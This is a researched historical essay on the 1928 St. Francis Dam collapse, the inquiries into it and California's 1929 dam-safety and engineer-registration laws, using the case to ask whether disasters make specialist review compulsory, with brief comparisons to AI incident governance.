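# The St. Francis Dam Failure of 1928 and AI Incidents: When Does a Disaster Make Specialists a Lasting Requirement?

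## The claim about geologists and how to test it

The city of Los Angeles's water bureau finished the St. Francis Dam, a concrete dam about 35 miles northwest of the city, in 1926. It gave way just before midnight on March 12, 1928, sending a flood more than 50 miles down the valleys to the Pacific. More than 400 people died, though the exact number is unknown. William Mulholland, the city's chief water engineer, had picked the site and overseen the design. According to the case study *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, nobody had the authority to review his work, and one end of the dam rested on fragile, fissured rock.

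Engineers and geologists still teach the collapse, and many of them credit it with a permanent change. They say that after 1928, large engineering works had to have an engineering geologist, who judges how rock, soil and water at a site will affect a structure. If they are right, one disaster made a kind of expert compulsory, and people who expect an accident to bring artificial intelligence under firmer rules have a precedent. But some people make a weaker claim than this, which would provide less of a precedent.

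### What people claim

According to the common encyclopedia wording, the 1928 failure and its 426 deaths brought the need for geologists on engineering works to worldwide attention, and more failures in the following years "also prompted" the requirement that engineering geologists work on large projects. The word "also" implies that St. Francis and the later failures together led to the requirement, so the passage doesn't show that one dam made geologists compulsory. It doesn't identify any law that contained the requirement.

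Other accounts make stronger claims. According to a 2022 lecture note from India's Gondwana Geological Society, the defective foundation made planners realise the importance of an engineering geologist for the first time. J. David Rogers, in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*, a guidebook that draws on some thirty years of study of the site, credits the disaster with "giving birth to the practice of engineering geology in California" and with bringing about professional registration for engineers and a state agency for dam safety. *Why Did The Dam Burst?*, an article in the magazine Invention & Technology, traces regulations still in force to the failure. Some local-history writing goes further and claims that the final say over dams passed from engineers to geologists.

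These claims are quite different. Rogers's is about one state, and elsewhere in the guidebook he puts it more modestly, as "raising consciousness about the need for engineering geologic input". Awareness of that need can grow a lot without anyone being required to hire a geologist.

The "first time" part is wrong. William Penning published the first book called *Engineering Geology* in England in 1880, and he opened it, as the New Zealand Geotechnical Society's *A biased view of the development of engineering geology in New Zealand* recounts, by blaming failed works on a lack of attention to geology. Closer to the dam, Bennett (2025), in *Jazz Age Geotechnical Engineering Part 6*, went back to a handbook on foundations from 1923, when Mulholland was overseeing the design of St. Francis. Charles Paul, who had been chief engineer of Arrowrock Dam in Idaho, wrote its pages on dams. Paul recommended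 "an investigation and report by an expert practical geologist". For concrete dams over 200 feet tall he accepted only firm, hard rock without open seams, fissures or faulting. (St. Francis stood 205 feet.)

Mulholland understood why a project might need a geologist. Rogers reports that in a 1918 lecture on earthquakes and the Los Angeles Aqueduct, Mulholland said he had been unable to get the money for a "qualified geologist" to map a tunnel that crossed the San Andreas fault.

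The advice was in print before the dam failed, but Paul called a geological examination only "desirable". An engineer could skip it to save money, or because he trusted his own judgment, without breaking any rule. The claim about St. Francis is that the disaster made geologists compulsory.

The later failures mentioned in the encyclopedia did happen. *Disappearing practice opportunities* (2019) groups the dam failures of 1928 to 1938 together and attributes them all to foundation problems. At Fort Peck, Montana, the US Army Corps of Engineers had nearly finished the largest earthfill structure in the world when its upstream shell liquefied in September 1938 and spread 5.2 million cubic yards of material into the reservoir. The Corps had a prestigious panel of consultants on the job, so a lack of experts does not easily explain the failure. The lesson drawn from Fort Peck is that experts should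 examine the ground closely before design and again as excavation exposes it.

### Four meanings of "requirement"

A specialist requirement is a rule or settled practice under which a project may not go ahead without a named kind of expert. People who say that geologists became "required" could mean any of four things, and the simplest way to tell them apart is by what happens to someone who doesn't comply.

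- It can be a professional custom. Most people who buy a house in the United States pay an inspector to look it over first. Usually no law makes them, and a buyer who skips the inspection mainly risks a bad roof.
- It can be a voluntary pledge. A supermarket chain announces that it will sell only cage-free eggs by a certain year. If it changes its mind, customers may complain, but there is usually nobody with the power to hold it to the date.
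- It can be a legal duty to submit to independent review, which is examination of a design or system by experts who do not answer to those who built it. A homeowner who adds a room typically has to let the city's inspector see the wiring before the walls close.
- It can be a licence without which a person may not practise. A pharmacist who loses her licence can't go on filling prescriptions, however good she is.

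Licensing geologists does not require anyone to hire them. A state can regulate who may practise as a geologist and still let a city build a dam without consulting one. A law can also require independent review but let the reviewing office decide whether the job needs a geologist. Custom is sometimes stricter than law. For example, if a mortgage lender won't lend without an inspection, the buyer has to get one even if no law requires it.

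Some of the bolder claims about St. Francis mix these meanings. "Birth of the practice" describes a custom, "professional registration" describes a licence, and "a state agency for dam safety" describes a body that could carry out independent review. These claims could all be true even if no rule required a dam to have a geologist.

### Disasters as focusing events

Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda a "focusing event". John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on why governments take up some problems and not others. He thought that problems usually need a push before officials notice them, and that a crisis or disaster can supply one. If a solution is already available and the political mood is favourable, a "window" opens in which change is possible. Kingdon defined the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland made it measurable in *After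 Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's definition in full. A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will draw.

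St. Francis fits that definition about as well as any event could, but that doesn't guarantee a change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues, Birkland among them, point out that many disasters fail to mobilise enough people to change an agenda, and that school shootings capture attention but don't often lead to new policy. Policy windows tend to open after accumulated experience of the same problem rather than after a single event, which is roughly what the "also" in the encyclopedia wording suggests. There are strong counterexamples, such as the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

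How people describe a failure also matters, because it narrows the fixes they will consider. People who blame the St. Francis failure on bad rock will want a geologist, while those who blame it on one man answering to nobody will want independent review, quite possibly by another engineer. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disaster alone doesn't determine which rule should follow.

Slower harms reach the agenda through what Kingdon called indicators, which are statistics that show a problem getting worse. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of doctors who began to report more deaths from opioid addiction in the early 2000s. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between indicators and disasters, because indicators that accumulate fast enough can affect a legislature much as a disaster does. This is relevant to AI, where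 the best-known deaths have come one at a time.

### Some terms from AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, often over many steps. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program might open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and try again, without a person approving each step. Developers test agents in a sandbox, an environment that they intend to isolate from outside systems. If the isolation fails, the agent can act on computers whose owners did not agree to the test.

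AI development today resembles Los Angeles in the 1920s mostly in who checks the work. Rogers writes that Mulholland's own staff did all the engineering calculations, without any external review. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) found that many AI labs were not open enough about their safety measures, testing procedures and governance, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify the labs' safety claims. The paper dates from May 2025, before several of the laws and pledges that now bear on the question.

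Whether AI has had a disaster comparable to St. Francis is a matter of opinion. *What will be AI's Challenger disaster*, an essay from November 2025, lists harms including the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in 2018, and the suicide of a child who had used a chatbot. It concludes that none was publicly catastrophic enough to force a complete rethinking of safety standards.

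I would be a mistake to look only for size, however.

The attention an incident gets doesn't closely match the harm it does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) recommends automated tools to flag incidents that the media over-report, such as viral cases of low severity. A count of headlines is therefore a poor guide to which incidents changed anything. The label "warning shot" is also a poor guide, because people in AI debates give it to a harmful but survivable event that might prompt action against larger risks, and whether such events do prompt action is in dispute.

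### Five questions for each case

The same questions work for a dam, a self-driving car and a chatbot.

1. What did law and custom require before the event? Writers who skip this can credit a disaster with something already under way. Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania nuclear plant in 1979, is a good example. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that shaped rules for other technologies, notes that safety regulation was already tightening by then and that companies had already cancelled many planned plants.
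2. What changed, and how soon? The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, whose work Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises, explain long periods without change by "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who gets access to it. A disaster can help to break one. But windows are short, lasting about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and the recovery. A rule that arrives within a year or two plausibly owes its existence to the event. One that arrives decades later probably needed other causes as well.
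3. Whom must a builder or developer now consult? The kind of expert matters. California's 1929 legislation, as Bennett describes it, put all dams under the supervision of a licensed engineer, and a licensed engineer is not a geologist.
4. Who enforces the rule, and against whom? California already had a licensing law for civil engineers in 1917, but it exempted municipal engineers, and Mulholland was one.
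5. Is the rule still in force? DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is no evidence that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing institutions. A rule that officials still apply decades later is better evidence, if not proof.

The events that AI Impacts lists in medical research allow a brief trial of these tests. In 1964 the public learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Hearings and lawsuits followed, and more research hospitals set up committees to review clinical studies, though this was still only custom. In 1971 news broke of the Willowbrook study, in which researchers deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, and in 1972 of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress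 passed the National Research Act in 1974, which led to institutional review boards. These boards still operate, and they must examine all research on human subjects at institutions that receive federal money, so the government can use funding to enforce the requirement. By these tests the reform was quick and durable and created a legal duty of independent review, although it took three scandals, the first of them ten years before the law.

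## The collapse of the St. Francis Dam and what the inquiries found

Mulholland wanted a reservoir near Los Angeles that could hold a year's supply of water, in case the San Andreas fault moved and cut the aqueduct from the Owens Valley. His first choice was Big Tujunga Canyon, but the ranchers there wanted more for their land than he would pay. In 1922 he turned to San Francisquito Canyon, which he knew from building the aqueduct. The canyon was broad and flat and then narrowed abruptly, so a fairly small dam would hold back a lot of water.

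### A copy of the Hollywood dam

The city's Bureau of Water Works and Supply was already working on a concrete dam above Hollywood, and it reused that design for the St. Francis Dam. Both were gravity dams, which hold back water by their weight.

At the coroner's inquest in 1928, the bureau's engineers had trouble saying who had designed the St. Francis Dam. W. W. Hurlbut, the senior office engineer, testified that his colleague Edgar Bayley had designed the Hollywood dam and that Mulholland then ordered the same cross-section for St. Francis. Bayley said that William Wilkinson had designed St. Francis. Rogers, in *Who Designed the Ill-Fated St. Francis Dam?* (2017), went through the 847-page transcript and concluded that nobody had made stability calculations for the St. Francis site and that the engineers had relied on the ones for Hollywood.

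The two dams stood on different rock. The Hollywood dam stands on sandstone, and its designers assumed a friction coefficient of two thirds, meaning the dam would not slide as long as the sideways push of the water was less than two thirds of the weight pressing down on the rock. Much of St. Francis rested on mica schist, which splits into thin, slippery sheets. When the jurors asked Bayley about the friction there, he guessed 0.25 to 0.30. Rogers thinks 0.36 to 0.58 is more realistic, which is still too low for the borrowed design.

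Hurlbut also testified that his office had received no outside advice or review. Mulholland knew how to get a review, since a board of consulting engineers had reviewed his aqueduct plans in 1906. State law didn't require him to get another, because it exempted cities with their own engineering departments.

Mulholland told the inquest that he had taken John Branner, a geology professor at Stanford, to the site and that Branner's opinion was favourable. Rogers places the visit between 1910 and 1912, when crews were boring the aqueduct tunnels nearby. Branner died in March 1922, nine months before the city surveyed the site, so he could not have reviewed the dam's design.

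The bureau's tests of the ground were crude. Workers dug pits in the reddish conglomerate on the west side of the canyon, filled them with water and checked whether the level fell. The level held, which looked reassuring, but according to Rogers the wet walls were crumbling into the pits and replacing the water that soaked away. City records also suggest that crews drilled ten holes in the stream bed, none deeper than 8 metres. When the jurors asked to see the rock cores, the engineers said that they had stored them in a tunnel near the dam and that the landslide had carried them away.

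The bureau then raised the dam by 10 feet in July 1924 and by another 10 feet in July 1925, but never widened the base. Each time, the reservoir's new capacity matched the amount of water the city had used the year before. The sideways force of water grows with the square of its depth, so a dam about 11 percent taller has to resist about 23 percent more force. Rogers thinks the second raising was probably the most important single factor in the collapse, and that the dam might have survived without it, at least for a while.

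### Leaks and the last day

As the concrete cured it shrank, and cracks opened all the way through the dam. In January and February 1928 crews plugged them on the downstream side with oakum, a tarred fibre used to caulk ships, and pumped cement in behind the oakum. By March 7 the water stood three inches below the spillway, and new leaks had appeared on both sides of the canyon.

On the morning of March 12, the dam keeper, Tony Harnischfeger, telephoned Mulholland to report a leak of dirty water. Muddy water can mean that a leak is carrying away the foundation. Mulholland drove out with his deputy, Harvey Van Norman, and they found that the water was clear at its source and picked up mud only lower down, where it ran over loose fill from a construction road. They told Harnischfeger that the dam was sound and left at about 12:30 p.m.

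Their reasoning was sound but incomplete. Clear water suggests that the leak isn't eroding the foundation, but it doesn't rule out uplift, as Rogers noted in *Reassessment of the St. Francis Dam Failure* (1992). Uplift is the upward pressure of water that seeps under or into a dam, and it reduces the weight holding the dam in place.

Shortly before midnight Ace Hopewell, a carpenter at the power station upstream, rode past the dam on a motorcycle and noticed nothing wrong. He stopped about a mile further on and heard crashing behind him. At 11:57:30 a power line on the east side of the canyon went dead. Five minutes later a wave more than 100 feet deep hit the city's other power station, a mile and a half below the dam, and killed all but three of the about 120 people who lived there. It then killed 84 of the 140 workers at a construction camp further downstream. The water reached the sea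 at about 5:30 a.m.

### How many people died

Most accounts put the death toll between about 420 and a little over 432, though some go past 450. The figures differ mainly because people have counted the missing differently. Twelve days after the flood, the Governor's commission counted 236 known dead and 200 missing. Rogers gives the official toll as 432, but adds that searchers never recovered 179 of the bodies and that the count left out an unknown number of Mexican migrant farm workers.

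Some of the missing had survived. *Roster of St. Francis Dam Victims* (Stansell, 2014) first listed 431 names, but Stansell later found 20 of the people in the 1930 census and by January 2018 had cut the list to 411. That number probably isn't final, since the list can't include labourers whose names were never recorded.

The figure of 426 deaths, which appears in the encyclopedia passage about geologists, is harder to trace. *1928 — March 12, St. Francis Dam Failure/Flood*, a page that compares published tolls, credits it to Saxena and Sharma's book *Dams: Incidents and Accidents*. It is unclear how they arrived at it. The figure falls within the usual range, but there is no reason to trust it more than the other published tolls.

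### What the inquiries concluded

About thirteen panels investigated the collapse. The Governor's commission was the quickest and became the most influential. It had four engineers and two geologists, George Louderback of Berkeley and Leslie Ransome of Caltech. The commission first met on March 19 and dated its report March 24.

Wiley, Louderback and colleagues, in *Report of the Commission Appointed by Governor C. C. Young*, blamed the foundations, above all the conglomerate under the west end. An old fault ran beneath that end of the dam, with schist on one side and conglomerate on the other. Ancient movement along the fault had crushed the conglomerate so thoroughly that only films of clay held it together. The fault had not moved since the city built the dam, and seismographs recorded no tremor on the night of the collapse. The conglomerate looked like rock when dry, but when the commissioners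 put a piece the size of an orange in water, it usually fell apart into sand and mud within an hour. They managed to test the strength of only one dry sample, which was less than a quarter as strong as the concrete above it.

In their account, water seeped into the conglomerate near the fault and softened it. The ground under the dam then blew out or sank, and the west end broke. The escaping water rushed across the canyon and cut away the schist on the east side, which brought down the east end too but left the middle standing.

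Wiley and colleagues thought failure was inevitable on such ground unless the builders could keep water out of it. They saw nothing wrong with gravity dams in general, and called the surviving middle section "most convincing evidence" that such dams are stable on good rock. They recommended that state authorities supervise the construction and upkeep of all such structures, because the people who build a dam get the benefits while others suffer if it fails.

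Their enthusiasm for the middle section may have been partly political. California's representatives were trying to get what became Hoover Dam through Congress that year, and the collapse of a concrete gravity dam threatened its prospects. According to *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, the commission passed over evidence that the middle had nearly failed as well. That evidence included a ladder that the engineer Carl Grunsky found about two weeks after the collapse, wedged in a large crack at the upstream foot of the surviving block.

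Rogers's harsher complaint, that the commission made one cursory visit and gathered no data of its own, seems too strong. Wiley and colleagues mention more than one visit, and they had state highway engineers survey the site and collect samples. But they took the dam's dimensions from the city's plans, and Rogers is right that those dimensions were wrong.

The coroner's inquest took longer and heard far more witnesses. Its nine jurors were mostly engineers and building contractors, and none seems to have had formal training in geology or foundations. They concluded that no city should build or run a large dam on "the sole judgment of one man, no matter how eminent". They wanted an independent authority to check the work because they believed anyone could make mistakes.

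### Which side failed first

In 1992 and in later work, Rogers argued that the commission had the sequence backwards and the collapse began on the east side. The hillside there was part of an enormous ancient landslide. Old slides like it had probably dammed the canyon long before Mulholland did, and the sediment behind them formed the flat valley that attracted him to the site.

The sequence in Rogers's reconstruction runs roughly as follows.

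1. As the reservoir filled, water soaked into the schist under the sloping east end of the dam and pushed upward on wedges of rock. By his estimate, two thirds of the full reservoir pressure was enough to lift the worst-placed wedge with the dam on top of it.
2. The old landslide began to creep and press against the dam. A family driving past between 8:30 and 9 that evening had to get their car over a step in the road about a foot high.
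3. Water burst through at the foot of the east end and washed away the bottom of the slope.
4. About half a million cubic yards of schist slid down, cut the power line and carried the east end of the dam across the face of the middle section.
5. The middle section shifted towards the gap, and the west end lost its support and broke.

The power line is good evidence for this order. It ran about 90 feet above the top of the dam, out of reach of the water, and it failed only minutes after Hopewell had ridden past without seeing anything unusual. On the west side, brush still grew on the slope down to about 50 feet below the full reservoir level. If the west end had failed first, the flood should have stripped that brush away.

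The commission had supposed from the wreckage that the west end went first, because big blocks from that end lay farther downstream than the blocks it could identify from the east. But it had not yet located an entire section of the east end. City surveyors later identified more of the pieces and found that the ones that had travelled farthest came from that section.

Rogers also has a better explanation of the water-level gauge, which recorded a drop of about three tenths of a foot in the last half hour or so before the collapse. He thinks the dam was tilting and moved the gauge with it. If the reservoir had fallen that much, thousands of cubic feet of water a second would have been pouring down the canyon, and none of the several people driving there saw it.

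There is strong evidence that the east side failed first, but the trigger is less certain. In 2017 Rogers wrote that plugging the cracks had "likely triggered" the collapse by trapping water at high pressure inside the dam. He had earlier put more weight on the second raising. He has analysed seven possible failure modes, and his calculations show the dam failing in each, so he warns against singling out any one defect. The order of failure does not show that the conglomerate was a safe foundation, since it may not have had time to fail before the east side did.

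### How much weight uplift removes

A rough, illustrative calculation shows why uplift matters so much. It uses the official dimensions of the tallest part of the dam: 205 feet (62.5 metres) high, 175 feet (53.3 metres) thick at the base and 16 feet (4.9 metres) thick at the top, with vertical faces for the top 23 feet and straight slopes below. The water is 62.4 metres deep and weighs 1 tonne per cubic metre. The dam's concrete weighed about 2.29 tonnes per cubic metre, based on the 143 pounds per cubic foot that Rogers reports.

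The uplift calculation follows a suggestion the engineer James B. Francis made in 1888. It assumes that the pressure under the dam equals full reservoir pressure at the upstream edge and falls steadily to zero at the downstream edge.

| Force on one metre of the dam's length | Calculation | Tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways push of the water | ½ × 62.4 × 62.4 | 1,950 |
| Weight of the concrete | 1,649 m² × 2.29 | 3,780 |
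| Uplift | ½ × 62.4 × 53.3 | 1,660 |
| Weight left after uplift | 3,780 − 1,660 | 2,120 |

Uplift removes about 44 percent of the dam's weight. If uplift is ignored, the sideways push is 0.52 times the weight, well below the two thirds that the designers assumed the rock could resist. Including uplift raises the ratio to 0.92, and a dam that relied on friction alone would slide. One of the textbooks Bayley used recommended allowing for two thirds of this uplift where there were no relief wells, which still gives a ratio of 0.73, above the assumed limit.

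The real dam was weaker than the one in the table. Rogers found that the inquiries never established its true cross-section, and he puts the base thickness at 148 feet. With that base, the water's push is about equal to the dam's weight after subtracting uplift. The downstream face also curved inward, so the dam contained less concrete than a straight slope implies, and uplift may have cancelled more than half of its weight.

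The calculation, however, ignores any support from the dam's curved shape or from the way its base was set into the rock. It also applies to the middle section, which stayed standing. The bureau had turned its ten boreholes there into relief wells, which let some of the water pressure escape. It put none under the sloping ends, which failed.

### How much blame Mulholland deserves

Mulholland took responsibility at the inquest. "If there was an error in human judgment, I was the human," he said, and added that he envied the dead. Elsewhere in his testimony he blamed a "hoodoo", or evil spirit, at the site.

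Rogers lists fourteen deficiencies in the dam but is fairly sympathetic, pointing out that many were common in the early 1920s, at least outside federal projects. Engineers still disagreed about uplift, and the textbooks in the bureau's office gave conflicting advice, with one saying that a designer could neglect it altogether. Engineers also had no accepted test for rock that falls apart in water until 1972.

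The historians Norris Hundley and Donald C. Jackson are more critical in their 2015 book *Heavy Ground*. The title was the aqueduct workers' name for the schist, which swelled when they dug into it, so Mulholland had reason to distrust that rock years before he built on it. *St. Francis Dam (California, 1928)*, which draws heavily on the book, compares the dam with the 1923 handbook that had advised hiring a geologist. The handbook described pumping cement into the rock under high dams as standard practice, but Mulholland didn't do this. It also called for trenches along the whole upstream edge and up the hillsides to block seepage, but an engineer who visited during construction saw no sign of any on the slopes. Engineers had been warning about uplift since 1911, when a dam failure at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people. They still argued over how to calculate it, but the handbook advised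 against ignoring it. Mulholland's wells covered 120 feet of the 661-foot-long dam.

The critics have the better of this, I think it is fair to say, on most of what Mulholland could control.

 

Nobody in 1923 could fairly have expected Mulholland to recognise the ancient landslide. But Rogers's list of the dam's deficiencies includes the failure to allow for its extra height and a seepage trench only 3 feet deep, which he considers too shallow to matter in a dam that tall "even in 1924". Both sides agree that Mulholland should have had someone outside the bureau look at the plans.

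### Would a geologist have saved the dam?

A geologist who studied the site properly before construction would probably have rejected it because of the conglomerate. Testing the rock took only a lump of it and a glass of water, and lawyers suing the city later did this in court. Wiley and colleagues called the geology "both simple and obvious", although they had the advantage of seeing it after the flood had scoured the canyon.

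The Hollywood dam had nearly the same cross-section as the St. Francis Dam, and its design also ignored uplift at the ends, but it stood on sandstone and didn't collapse. This suggests the ground made the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the city halved the Hollywood reservoir's depth in 1929 and later piled earth against the dam.

Even a geologist might not have been enough. Branner was an eminent geologist, and he apparently liked the site. Rogers counts four prominent geologists who saw it before or after the collapse: Branner, Louderback, Ransome and Bailey Willis of Stanford. Only Willis recognised the ancient landslide, in an article published in June 1928. Rogers walked the canyon for years without noticing it, until he read about Willis's work. He cites a count of 153 dams in the United States that stand on or against old landslides, usually because nobody had recognised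 the landslides beforehand.

Even a geologist who missed the landslide might have prevented the failure by judging the conglomerate unsafe, but only if Mulholland had listened. Mulholland was free to choose which expert to ask, show him the canyon before there was a design, and then raise the dam by 20 feet without asking again. An outside engineer with the power to refuse approval could have caught the narrow base and the missing wells, which a geologist might have left to the engineers.

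To address this problem of authority, the commission recommended state supervision and the jury recommended independent experts. Neither the commission, in its three conclusions, nor the jury, in its famous passage, called for a geologist.

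## The California dam law of 1929 and what it required

When Los Angeles surveyed the St. Francis site in December 1922, California law already required the state to approve the plans for any dam ten feet high or more before it was built. But the law exempted cities with their own engineering departments, including Los Angeles. The legislature's main change after the disaster was to remove that exemption.

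### The laws of 1915 and 1917

California first tried to regulate dams in 1915. The legislature required builders to submit their plans to the State Engineer for approval, but it set no penalty for those who didn't. Compliance was "essentially voluntary", according to the National Park Service's *St. Francis Dam (Site of), Los Angeles County, California*.

In January 1916 storms dropped between 8 and 20 inches of rain on San Diego County. Water more than three and a half feet deep poured over Sweetwater Dam and washed out the dike at its south end. On January 27 the reservoir behind Lower Otay Dam rose nine and a half feet in ten hours and began to spill over the top. The dam was made of loose rock, and it failed within five minutes once the overflow started to erode it. Rogers's *Brief Overview of Dam Safety Legislation in California* attributes 30 deaths to the Lower Otay failure and 8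 to the flooding at Sweetwater.

The State Reclamation Board was already studying dam safety because it thought the 1915 law was too weak. In August 1916 it recommended that the state supervise the planning, construction, maintenance and operation of storage reservoirs. The legislature passed a new dam law in 1917, but the law gave the board less than it had asked for.

The 1917 law had penalties, and the California Department of Public Works' *Procedure for Securing State Approval of Formation of Irrigation Districts* (1922) reprints the main section. Anyone who built a dam without written approval faced a fine of $500 to $2,000, and each further day counted as a separate offence. An owner, contractor or employee who knowingly let the work depart from the approved plans committed a felony and could go to prison for one to five years. The same applied to a state inspector who knew about the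 departure and did not report it.

The law exempted certain dams that held back mining debris, and it left the dams of water utilities to the State Railroad Commission. It also exempted dams built by "a municipal corporation maintaining a department of engineering". The legislators presumably thought that a city with its own engineers could make sure its dams were safe.

The 1917 act regulated dams and did not license engineers, though people sometimes mistake it for a licensing law. Its exemption applied to the city as the builder.

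Cities were the most important gap in state supervision, but not the only one. The Railroad Commission oversaw the construction of 46 dams between 1917 and 1929, and it complained that it had neither clear authority nor enough money to monitor the upkeep of existing ones. According to the California Department of Water Resources' *Dams Within Jurisdiction of the State of California* (1965), the state supervised fewer than half of California's dams before 1929, and many had no state or federal supervision.

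If the 1917 law had covered Los Angeles, Mulholland's bureau would have had a harder time building the St. Francis Dam. The state's 1922 instructions asked for a stress sheet for any concrete dam and a log of the test pits and borings. The bureau would have had to calculate the stresses for the site or submit the Hollywood figures as if they applied to St. Francis. Raising the dam twice without going back to the state could have been a felony. The State Engineer might still have approved the dam, but he would have had to do so in writing.

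### What changed in 1929

The new dam law took effect on August 14, 1929, seventeen months after the collapse. Several accounts say the legislature passed it that day, which is probably wrong. August 14 was most likely when that session's new laws took effect. *Updating the Hoover Dam Documents* reprints an unrelated California act that the governor approved on March 4, 1929, and that also took effect on August 14.

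The California Department of Water Resources describes three main features of the law. The state had to examine and approve existing dams. It had to approve plans for new dams, and for any enlargement, alteration, repair or removal of old ones, and supervise the work. It also had to supervise how owners maintained and operated their dams, which would have given it a say over the leaks at St. Francis.

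The table compares the new law with the old one. An acre-foot is the amount of water that would cover an acre one foot deep.

| | 1917 law | 1929 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height at which the law applied | 10 feet | 25 feet |
| Or amount of water held | 3 million gallons (about 9 acre-feet) | 50 acre-feet (about 16 million gallons) |
| Dams built by cities with engineering departments | Exempt | Under the State Engineer |
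| Dams of water utilities | Under the Railroad Commission | Under the State Engineer |

The 1929 law raised the thresholds, so it left out many small dams that the earlier law had covered and was weaker in that one respect. But the dams it added were large ones above towns, like St. Francis, which had held about 38,000 acre-feet. Federal dams stayed outside the law because a state can't regulate the federal government's own works.

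The legislature gave the State Engineer $200,000 and three years to examine every dam in the state. It also let him hire consultants.

The law covered dams that were already built or under construction. Every owner of a dam completed before August 14, 1929 had to apply for its approval, with a separate application for each dam, according to wording later added to the state's Water Code and reproduced in Justia's *2007 California Water Code Article 3* (2007). Builders of an unfinished dam could keep working once they had applied, but only until the state ordered them to change the design. Under a neighbouring part of the code, also reproduced by Justia, a dam counted as finished if it was at least 90 percent built on that date. Without these rules, the state would have had no authority over a very large dam that Los Angeles County was then building.

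### Did the law require a geologist?

As far as the state's own summary and Rogers's accounts show, none of the law's three main features required a dam owner to hire a geologist or submit a geologist's report. The State Engineer could employ consultants, but only "as deemed necessary", in Rogers's words, so he could decide whether a dam needed a geologist and how many.

The law required dam owners to submit to independent review led by an engineer. This is what the Governor's commission and the coroner's jury had asked for. It doesn't directly support the claim that the disaster made geologists compulsory. A State Engineer who cared about geology could refuse to approve a dam until he had seen a geologist's report, and owners who expected that would hire a geologist in advance. But that depended on who held the office and how he used it.

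The State Engineer was also asking for geological information before St. Francis was built. In July 1922, five months before the city surveyed the canyon, the California Department of Public Works told builders to submit "geologic reports and records of geologic examinations" of the dam site with their specifications. The instructions were office procedure, and the section of the 1917 act that they reprint doesn't mention geology. Still, an irrigation district that wanted to build a modest dam in 1923 would have read that the state expected some geological information, while Los Angeles could build St. Francis without submitting anything to the state.

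This makes it harder to credit the disaster with the idea of geological review. Existing reviews already took some account of geology, and the disaster led California to extend them to dams that had not been covered.

### Registration of engineers

In the same session the legislature passed a law requiring civil engineers to register with the state. California had licensed land surveyors since 1891, but until 1929 anyone could practise civil engineering.

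Engineers had been trying to get a registration law for years. Both houses passed a bill in 1925, but it never became law. Rogers writes that it failed to win the governor's approval, while *Engineering and Science*, Caltech's magazine, reports that a clerical error kept it from being signed. Supporters of registration formed the California Engineers Registration Association on March 10, 1928, two days before the dam broke, and by November it had 600 members. The mining and mechanical engineers' societies opposed the bill until the end, and the act covered only civil engineers.

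Once the law was fully in force, an applicant had to be at least 25 and have six years of professional experience, including one year in charge of work. An engineering degree counted as four of those years. Four engineers who weren't related to the applicant had to vouch for him, and then he took a written examination.

Engineers already in practice could register without the examination until June 30, 1930, although the board interviewed many of them and didn't count work as a construction labourer as engineering experience. The board accepted 5,035 (88 percent) of the about 5,700 people who applied in the first year, and the next 5,000 registrations took 25 years.

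William Mulholland was among those registered, with number 2779. Engineers had pressed for the law after his dam collapsed, but it would not have stopped him from designing that dam.

The law mattered more over time, because new engineers had to pass the examination and the California Supreme Court soon ruled that a contract for engineering services was invalid if the engineer was unregistered. But the act did nothing for geologists. Its definition of civil engineering included foundations, including those of dams, and "the investigation of the laws, phenomena and forces of nature" in connection with such works. If anything, it confirmed that judging the ground was an engineer's job. California did not license geologists until decades later.

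Bennett's statement that the 1929 legislation put all dams under a licensed engineer seems to combine the two laws. The dam law gave the State Engineer the power to approve or reject dams, and the registration law governed who could design them.

### The inspections

Between August 1929 and November 1931, the State Engineer's staff inspected 827 dams. They found roughly a third safe enough. Another third needed more investigation, such as borings or an underwater inspection, before the staff could judge their safety. The remaining third needed repairs or alterations.

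That is about thirty dams a month, at around $240 a dam if the whole $200,000 went on these inspections. Many of the inspections must have been quick. The large middle group of dams, which the inspectors looked at but couldn't judge, also suggests this. Even so, the programme was more than a formality, since the inspectors found fault with one dam in three.

Rogers notes that the dams needing work often had a problem with their spillways, the channels that carry floodwater safely past a dam. This was the danger at Lower Otay, where water went over the top. Fixing a spillway takes a good estimate of the largest likely flood and some hydraulics, so a geologist would not have been much help. The people who wrote the law were responding to a foundation failure, but its general power of review also caught unrelated defects, many of which would have been missed under a rule that only required a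 geologist.

A second round of inspections, which ended in July 1936, covered 950 dams, 588 of them under the state's authority. Again, about a third needed repairs. This is a little surprising, because the National Park Service says that owners repaired the dams the first survey had found unsafe. Perhaps the second inspections were more thorough, or the repairs took a long time.

### The San Gabriel dam

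The law's first big test came almost at once. The Los Angeles County Flood Control District was building what would have been the largest concrete dam in the world at the Forks, a site in San Gabriel Canyon in the mountains northeast of the city. Rogers gives its planned height as 500 feet and the National Park Service as 425. The district had awarded the contract in September 1928, six months after St. Francis failed, without needing the state's permission because it was exempt too.

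On June 26, 1929, the contractor packed 193,000 pounds of explosive into tunnels in the canyon wall and brought down 160,000 cubic yards of rock. The blast left the rest of the wall badly fractured. On September 16 another 200,000 cubic yards slid into the canyon, and work stopped.

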